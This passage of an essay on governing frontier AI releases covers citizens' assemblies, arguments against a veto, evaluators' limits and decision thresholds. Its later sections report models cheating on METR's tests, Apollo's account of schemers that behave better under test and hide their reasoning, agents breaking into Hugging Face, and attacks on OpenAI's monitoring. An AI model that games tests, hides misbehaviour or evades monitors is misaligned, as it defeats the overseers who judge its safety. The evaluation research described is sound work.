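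In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to having more people take part in more decisions about AI, from its development to its deployment. He argues that such participation meets no real demand for legitimacy and duplicates existing institutions. He also objects that it uses so many resources that it creates injustices of its own, takes too narrow a moral view, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to call for it. He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

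Himmelreich's objection about legitimacy is convincing for most product decisions, such as how cheerful a chatbot should sound, which don't need a public vote. It fails for a release that could kill strangers, because the company imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. His objection about duplication is harder to answer, since Congress and the courts already exist and could take charge of dangerous releases. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions. But Himmelreich's preferred remedy is compatible with Estlund's argument, and neither gives evaluators a right to decide.

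None of this refutes Estlund's claim that expertise alone doesn't confer authority, which Brennan himself accepts. The requirement that a justification be acceptable to every qualified point of view is much more doubtful. Critics argue that hardly any political arrangement, democracy included, could meet it, since a reasonable person can also doubt that elections produce wise decisions. Without that requirement, the mere suspicion that evaluators share a bias is not enough to reject an evaluator body's claim to power, but it is still a good reason to recruit evaluators from several fields and let outsiders challenge their findings.

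### Three ways to decide a contested release

Suppose a developer has a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in hospital software. Evaluators agree that hospitals could use it to fix hundreds of flaws. Some evaluators put the chance that criminals will use it to shut down a region's hospitals within a year at 1%, and others put it at 5%. The developer wants to release the model to everyone next month. Its critics want only hospitals and their software suppliers to have it for the first six months.

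Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, argues that citizens should set society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and experts should find the means. For example, voters and their representatives might decide in advance that better software is worth at most a 2% chance of a regional shutdown. Specialists would then choose the release plan that met this limit at the least cost.

The limit doesn't settle this case, because the immediate release meets it under one estimate and exceeds it under the other. Somebody has to choose which estimate to act on, and the choice depends on whether it is worse to delay a useful tool or to release a dangerous one. That is a judgment about aims, but it arises here in the experts' half of the work. Legislators could return it to the citizens' half by setting a rule, such as acting on the more worrying estimate whenever qualified evaluators disagree.

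Citizens may also struggle to agree on aims precise enough to use. In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation* (2020), a review of Lafont's book, Christiano describes the challenge that good-faith disagreement about values seems to leave little consensus except on very abstract points. Almost everyone would vote to keep hospitals safe, but that doesn't help specialists decide whether to allow deployment next month or next summer.

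The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court" for scientific disputes in the 1960s and 1970s. *Zeynep Pamuk's "Politics and Expertise"* (The Page 99 Test, 2022) describes his plan, in which scientists would defend rival positions and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist judges. President Ford supported it, but the federal court was never created, according to Gavi's *Could 'Science Courts' help build public trust?* The idea returned in 2018 as an undergraduate course at the University of Minnesota, where students argue both sides of an issue before a jury of local volunteers.

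In 1976, Minnesota tried the idea of a science court on a dispute over a power line across farmland. Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) recounts that scientists were to serve as judges and consider only the facts. The farmers rejected the court as a ploy to give power to unelected experts. They had a point, because a court limited to the facts could not consider whether they should have to put up with the line.

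Pamuk, a political theorist, keeps the cross-examination but replaces the scientist judges with a jury of randomly chosen citizens, who consider facts and values together. As she explains in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the scientists on each side question one another to expose the uncertainty in their views. The jurors bring their own political beliefs and choose one of two policies. Their choice is advisory, and the government can reject it.

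In the hospital case, the evaluators who estimated 1% and 5% would have to explain to each other, in front of the jury, how they reached those numbers. The jury would recommend immediate release or the six-month delay, and an official would decide. This would probably make the disagreement much clearer than two written reports could. It would also take time, and showing jurors the unrepaired flaws could help attackers. If both teams came from the same small community, they might not question an assumption they shared, so the organisers would do better to include people who run hospital computer systems.

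A **citizens' assembly** is a larger group that organisers choose by lot, usually with adjustments to make it resemble the population. Its members hear from experts and deliberate for several days. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept and at reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately, but that they are too slow to diagnose a technical incident and lack the specialised knowledge to do so.

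An assembly would therefore do most of its work on the hospital model before anyone had built it. It might decide that essential services should get time to repair their software before the public gets a model that can break into it. A regulator would apply this rule to the release, probably by delaying it, and could act within days. A later assembly would judge whether the regulator had followed the rule and whether the rule was sensible. The same arrangement could govern emergencies, with an assembly setting limits in advance on what officials may do.

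*Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?* explains that Lafont extends her objection to assemblies because she thinks the "rule of the randomly selected" bypasses the wider public just as rule by experts does. People outside the assembly haven't heard the arguments and have no more reason to defer to its members than to scientists. This objection is persuasive if the assembly's decision is final, but much less so if the assembly reports to a legislature that can debate its proposals in public and reject them.

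Kevin Frazier would go further and let randomly chosen citizens set conditions for federal purchases of AI. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 people who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, and the federal government would buy only from developers whose models followed one of them. The government's testing centre would evaluate the models but could not choose the constitutions. The plan separates choosing values from testing models fairly neatly, but it wouldn't settle the hospital case, because a model can follow an excellent constitution and still be dangerous to release next month.

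### What assemblies on AI have done so far

The Swiss university EPFL held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed a survey, 177 offered to take part. A weighted lottery then chose 40 of them to balance age, sex, education and political views. They met for four days over two weekends and agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans, and support for people changing careers.

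A lottery doesn't fully answer Estlund, because some people are more likely to volunteer than others. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those surveyed and 49% of the volunteers, and people on the political right were less likely to volunteer. The weighting reduced the university-educated share to about 38%. But organisers can correct only for traits they have measured, and people who spend two weekends discussing AI may be more worried or more enthusiastic about it than their neighbours.

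In November 2025, a deliberative forum brought together a representative sample of people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts before giving their final opinions. They were broadly enthusiastic about agents but wanted humans to stay involved in what the agents did.

Developers have run larger exercises. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes one from 2023 in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas, the model's answers were less biased than the standard version's. Meta held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. The companies decided what to do with the results. In January 2026,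 Anthropic published a new constitution for its models, written by a small internal team with help from outside experts and the model itself.

None of these exercises asked participants whether a developer should release a particular model. The closest proposal came in September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's essay. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that evaluators whom the developers engage, and who apply the developers' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to provide a witness that all sides can believe. The assembly would still depend on evaluators to tell it what was happening inside the companies.

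Members of the public don't necessarily share the philosophers' suspicion of experts. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to deal with AI guardrails. In the Swiss survey, which only about a tenth of those invited answered, more respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly (57%) than trusted the Swiss authorities to do so (42%). But when asked who should have primary responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, only 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees, and 27% didn't know.

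## The case against giving any outside body a veto

Estlund and Lafont object to letting specialists decide for everyone else. Other critics, who agree on little else, oppose giving anyone a new veto. They include President Trump, who wants the United States to stay ahead of China; Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that companies use to train AI; and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who fear that controls on who may release a model would concentrate power and leave society worse defended.

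### The administration: the president is guardrail enough

Two days after Amodei called for slower development, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'* quotes his plea not to "kill the Golden Goose". He had been less categorical the day before, when he accepted that AI needs some regulation, without saying what kind, and predicted that AI would do more good than bad "by a lot", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

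David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also reminded them that they would face enormous product-liability claims if a model enabled a damaging cyberattack. On this argument, a developer can see the danger, can stop, and has a financial reason to do so.

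Liability gives companies a weaker reason to be careful when the possible damage exceeds what they could pay. Amodei warned in his essay that a swarm of AI agents might soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

Trump's position still allows the government to stop a model. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that he claimed his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and that it had briefly halted two of the company's models in June. In effect, he wants to keep that power at the president's discretion rather than give it to someone else or write rules for it.

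### Huang: regulate products and keep moving

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told Salesforce's annual conference on September 15, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called safety an engineering problem and said the choice between speed and safety is a false one. But he also said a company should pause and reassess if it senses it is losing control of its development (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"*).

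Two days later, at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, he urged lawmakers to regulate products instead (Stanciuc, *Regulate the products*, 2026). Presumably, a medical regulator would then check a system that reads scans, but nobody would have to approve the general-purpose model it is built on.

Huang then told CBS News that the country should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). He put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. A few weeks earlier, he had advised labs to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

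Huang's later statements are more cautious. He resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November and returned by early December. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview on December 1, he supported access to both open and closed models if they undergo "appropriate evaluation and security safeguards", in the words of IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*. That condition could mean anything from a company's own tests to outside approval. Nvidia would lose sales if its customers slowed down, which is a reason to check Huang's arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

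### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have no such stake, and they make the most careful case against a veto. Their long essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. It predicts that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations take time to change how they work.

The essay opposes "nonproliferation", which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. Its examples include licences to build or distribute powerful models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A veto over releases would be a policy of this kind. The authors give three main reasons to expect such policies to fail:

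- Whether a capability is harmful depends on context that a model often lacks. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a thief.
- The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule.
- A society that relies on keeping a capability scarce is badly exposed when someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one.

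They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, they would counter AI-written scams by improving email filters and browser protections, and biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting dangerous materials. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

According to Jotwell, their target is safety legislation they see as overly aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. They support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

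The essay's claim that risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it has become harder to defend since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them, so the incident doesn't refute the case for resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify restrictions on what companies can release. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A veto that Congress created would have the first two features but not the third. Narayanan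 and Kapoor don't rule out extraordinary measures, but they want a stronger justification for them.

Narayanan (2026) has since qualified the argument, writing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September, he wrote that a fully closed loop of this kind is arguably a better target for regulation than computing power or levels of harm. He didn't propose a veto, but a rule against closing the loop would be useless unless someone could enforce it inside a developer.

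### Benefits that nobody counts

An approval body's wrongful refusals may never be discovered, so the patients a blocked model would have helped can't complain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits a country gives up by restricting AI.

Some of those benefits are protective. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* points out that an AI system able to design a deadly virus might also help scientists develop a vaccine quickly. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Suppose attackers will have an equally good open-weight model five months after a developer finishes a new one. If a regulator takes four months to approve the developer's model, a water company has one month instead of five to find and repair the flaws in its systems.

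This argument doesn't depend on AI being a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that it is, but says their policy conclusions may still be right, because delaying defensive capabilities is especially dangerous if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

Supporters of a veto can reply that the regulator could give the water company the model immediately and make everyone else wait, which would give defenders a longer head start than a general release would. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think voluntary testing before deployment could give defenders more time if governments do it well. The Persuasion article also calls for independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems. Supporters can add that delaying a release usually just postpones its benefits, while the harm from a catastrophe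 can be permanent.

The reply is convincing for a short hold with exceptions, but much less so for an open-ended review, during which some patients will die. It also depends on officials quickly identifying everyone who needs early access. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies are among the worst-defended targets, and they are easy to leave off a list of trusted users.

The argument about delay is strongest against a rule that every release needs approval. It applies to a power to trigger only in the few cases where an evaluator raises an alarm and an authority then suspends the model. It does not apply to a power to report, unless the law makes the developer wait for the report before launching.

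### Compliance that only large companies can afford

If approval cost a developer $20 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of that. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend 20%, and might have nothing else to sell while it waited for approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the resulting concentration would be dangerous as well as unfair. If thousands of applications run on the same model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would also have the deep access to advanced models that safety research requires.

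Legislators can exempt smaller companies. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and the FRONTIER Act's threshold is ten times higher. Concentration also has causes unrelated to safety rules. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google use exclusivity agreements that shut out competitors. He suggests remedies drawn from railroad and utility regulation, including rules against discrimination between customers and, if necessary, splitting companies up.

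Exempting small companies is safe only if their models are much less dangerous, but Narayanan and Kapoor say open-weight models are just months behind the best closed ones. If a regulator exempted the developers of open-weight models, it would miss some dangerous models, and including them would bring back the problem of cost. The government could pay for small developers' tests, but the developers would still have to wait for the results.

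Compulsory audits cost money even when the auditor can only publish findings, so this argument also counts against legally requiring companies to admit such evaluators. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor describe auditing and transparency as common ground with people who fear AI more than they do. A power to trigger adds little cost until an evaluator raises an alarm, whereas a veto adds the risk that a company with one product can't sell it.

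### A lever for politicians

A company that needs outside approval for every launch has a reason to please whoever grants it. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about an election could delay its next version and cite safety as the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor see a worrying example of this kind of control in the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software. The government imposed export controls, proposed compulsory "backdoors" through which it could read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor ask those who want extraordinary powers over AI where those powers would stop,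 for example whether they would include banning open-weight models or restricting researchers' movements.

The best answer is that politicians already have a way to control AI companies. The administration halted Anthropic's models without a new statute, and Trump presented his power over the company as a reason not to pass one. If the law stays as it is, that control continues with no published standard for which models are too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would at least require written findings and eventually allow a court to review them. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, a power created through normal lawmaking is less extraordinary than one a president improvises.

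This answer works only if the new procedure replaces the old powers. If Congress created a veto but left export controls available for the same purpose, a company would have to satisfy two sets of officials. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators to one in charge of everything. Requiring two regulators to agree before blocking a model would make political abuse harder, but also make it harder to stop a dangerous model.

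The same worry applies, less strongly, to a power to trigger. The warning would go to the officials the critics distrust and could give them a pretext to block a model, but they would need an evaluator to supply it. Independent reports mostly help the critics' cause, because an official who blocks a model for political reasons will find the decision harder to defend when several evaluators have published evidence that the model is safe.

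### Development that moves elsewhere

Trump claims that only China is happy about opposition to AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepts the need for some guardrails but warned that the country would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. Development could move abroad, either because American companies take their work there or because they stay and fall behind foreign rivals that don't have to wait.

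A legislature can make moving abroad less attractive by requiring approval for any model sold in its market. A company that moved its laboratory to another country would still need approval to sell to Americans, just as American companies must follow European rules to sell in Europe. This wouldn't prevent a company from using a model internally abroad, or a foreign developer from publishing weights for anyone to download.

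The second kind of move depends on how long the delay is and how large the lead is. Trump says the United States leads every other country "by a lot". If he is right, a review of several weeks would not eliminate that lead. Narayanan and Kapoor think that adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months, so a six-month review could use up the entire lead. Altman, whose company has much to lose from foreign competition, still wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

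Governments could also agree to slow down together. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October that the United States "absolutely must" work with China because AI will be "potentially dangerous", according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Says US ‘Absolutely Must’ Work With China*. An agreement would considerably weaken this argument against a veto, but each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

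Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have much reason to race each other to the lowest safety standards, because a country that deploys AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race as nuclear weapons did. But their comparison omits cyberattacks on other countries, which are a large part of what governments fear.

This argument hardly counts against reports because they don't delay anyone, although a careless report could reveal something to foreign rivals. How strongly the argument counts against a power to trigger depends on what the authority does with the warning. A 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act could erase most of a developer's few-month lead, but only on the model the order covered.

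## Whether evaluators can measure danger, and who sets the acceptable risk

Whether evaluators report, warn or block, they have to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, and in 2026 they often can't with much confidence. Better tests would help, but somebody would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable.

### Three results for one model

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. A model with a time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours.

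In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested on the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests would check.

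The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The middle estimate's range extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks.

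It makes sense to count cheating as failure, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task as intended. But if an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems, breaking into the test is some evidence that it can, which is a reason to count it as success. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, though it may seem the neutral choice.

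METR still judged that Sol was not significantly better at software and research than the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this judgment on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

That was a reasonable judgment, but the trend is a rough guide. In January, METR (2026) calculated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over its whole series, which starts with GPT-2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by between three and four, and the faster rate by eight.

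### Too few hard tests

An estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its set of tasks. Longer tasks take a lot of work to add because people have to do them first. Adding one 270-hour task, with three people timed on it, would take 810 hours of skilled work.

Hard cybersecurity tests have a different cost, which is buying the software flaws they use. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, a commercial evaluator, for a harder version of a popular test. The new version would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran it.

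Evaluators are also short of time. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. A short test is likely to find fewer problems than a long one, so a clean result means little unless the evaluator also reports how much testing it did.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's newer results and warned that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also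 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results suggest that a time horizon based on coding tasks can make a model look more capable than it is at other work. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete, because tests favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. He relies on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He writes that the length of tasks models could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

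Naam's criticism is a good reason to doubt forecasts of how soon AI will automate research. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker doesn't need a tool that works 80% of the time. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, it has an 88% chance of getting in at least once in twenty tries.

### Testing only the final version

Tests before release usually examine the finished model. In January 2025, METR argued against relying on these tests, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. Apollo Research warns that some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it.

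Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) explains what an evaluator might miss by seeing only the final version of a model. A scheming model escapes detection if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Its earlier versions may be easier to catch. For example, a developer might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and train it on more pleasant examples. After enough rounds, the model may learn to write pleasant reasoning whatever it is going to do, and an evaluator who arrived then would see only that reasoning.

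Apollo therefore wants evaluators to test intermediate versions, inspect training data and review a record of how the developer responded to warning signs. Evaluators could do this during training, so it need not delay a release. But Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access, because no one has seen a schemer emerge in ordinary training.

METR's view of Sol shows how hard misbehaviour is to interpret. METR knew that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these problems, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It said conventional tests before deployment could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access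 to the developer's internal systems.

Later events weakened METR's reason for reassurance. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the next month. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. These events show that OpenAI could catch many problems and still have gaps in its monitoring, but they don't show that METR misjudged Sol.

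A model can also become more dangerous after its release. The UK AISI suggests retesting when a developer makes a significant change, such as connecting the model to web search or letting customers fine-tune it, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. Safeguards need repeated checks too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses. The company then raised its estimate of some chemical and biological risks.

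### When assessors disagree

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR had seen material that Anthropic kept from the public. It objected to the strength of Anthropic's case, and an assessor can do so while also thinking that the risk is low.

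Outside assessors also disagree about method. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo doesn't trust test environments on their own and wants to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reading random samples of a model's work doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems. Both have a point, since samples show what the model has done for its users so far and tests can put it in situations that no user has yet created.

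Transluce has found that models' behaviour also depends on who seems to be asking. Its researchers gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. An embedded evaluator using a staff account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than a customer would.

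Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit. If two evaluators reached opposite conclusions about a release, an official would have no agreed way to tell whose work was better.

### What a failed test means

In this invented example, developers finish 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. An evaluator's test flags 80% of the dangerous models, but also 10% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
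|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged models, 40 are dangerous, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. The chance for a cleared model is about 1.2%, since 10 of the 865 cleared models are dangerous.

The test is useful, because without it the evaluator could say only that each model had a 5% chance of being dangerous. But about 70% of its alarms are false, because safe models outnumber dangerous ones nineteen to one, and even a small error rate among the safe models produces many false alarms.

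If every flag automatically stopped a release, the evaluator would stop 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. If a flag instead led a public authority to order a second test, the authority could clear most of those 95. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first, but its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous models and about 10 of the 95 safe ones, so a model that failed both tests would have about a 77% chance of being dangerous. However, eight of the dangerous models would pass the second test.

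Evaluators are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes. Two evaluators who use the same tasks, or who both see only the final version of a model, will tend to miss the same dangerous models and raise the same false alarms. A second evaluation is most useful when it uses different methods.

### When to block

Deciding whether to release a model requires both the probability that it is dangerous and a comparison of the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let p be that probability, B the benefit people lose if a safe model is blocked, and L the loss they suffer if a dangerous one is released.

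Releasing the model carries an expected loss of p × L. Blocking it carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × B, because blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe. Blocking is better when

p × L > (1 − p) × B,

which rearranges to

**p > B / (B + L).**

Suppose p is about 30% for a flagged model. If releasing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as blocking a safe one (L = 10B), the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and an official following the rule would block the model. If it is only twice as bad (L = 2B), the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%, and the official would release it. Two officials could accept the same test result, understand it correctly, and still make opposite decisions.

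The formula also shows when the test is worth running, since the result affects the decision only when L is between about 2.4 and 85.5 times B. The rule is to release even flagged models below that range and to block even cleared ones above it.

A catastrophe that kills thousands of people could easily be more than 85.5 times as bad as the loss of a useful product. An approval body that relied on this test would then have to refuse every model. The body would do better to look for a test that misses fewer dangerous models. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models instead of 80%, a cleared model would have only about a 0.06% probability of being dangerous, and the rule would block it only if L exceeded 1,700 times B.

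In practice, a regulator can do more than approve or block a model. It could hold the model back for a month, which gives up much less than blocking it for good. But if nobody uses the month to test the model further or repair the systems it threatens, the hold only postpones the danger.

### Why the standard of evidence depends on values

The philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* gives the classic form of the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed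 to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

Under the blocking rule, an evaluator who calls a model "safe" at p = 5% is acting as if L were less than 19 times B, even if she has never thought about either. Someone who considered the possible harm far worse would not have called the model safe.

Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists can make harmful mistakes long before they accept a conclusion, including when they choose a method or classify their data. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, in which three assessments of the same liver slides over twelve years produced different tumour counts. Whether a pathologist has reason to record a cancer on a borderline slide depends on whether they mainly want to avoid missing one or to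 avoid needless regulation.

Sol's cheating attempts were ambiguous in the same way as the borderline slides. An evaluator who most feared missing a dangerous ability would have reason to count them as successes, while one who most feared a false alarm would count them as failures. METR had a good reason to follow its standard method, since an evaluator who picks a method after seeing the results can get almost any answer. But an evaluator who adopts a standard method also chooses which mistakes to avoid, just before seeing the results rather than after.

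The same is true of the 50% success rate used to define the time horizon. A company that wants to replace an employee needs a much higher rate, while an attacker who can try again every hour may need a much lower one.

### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child should demand more certainty that the batch is safe than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a monkey. A scientist who reports the probability that it is safe lets each of them apply their own standard, which a simple verdict of "safe" would not.

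For frontier AI, this means evaluators should supply p, and someone else should compare B with L. At present the developer usually does both. For example, METR judged Sol against a "Critical" threshold that OpenAI wrote. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety processes and governance but can't replace them. The FRONTIER Act would move part of this choice to evaluators by having them weigh benefits against risk. Jeffrey's reply counts against both arrangements and fits Thomas Christiano's division of labour between citizens and experts.

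To follow Jeffrey, evaluators would have to report numbers or ranges. METR did this when it estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Phrases such as "very low risk" are much less useful. If one reader takes "very low" to mean one in 100 and another takes it to mean one in 10,000, they may make opposite decisions while thinking they agree.

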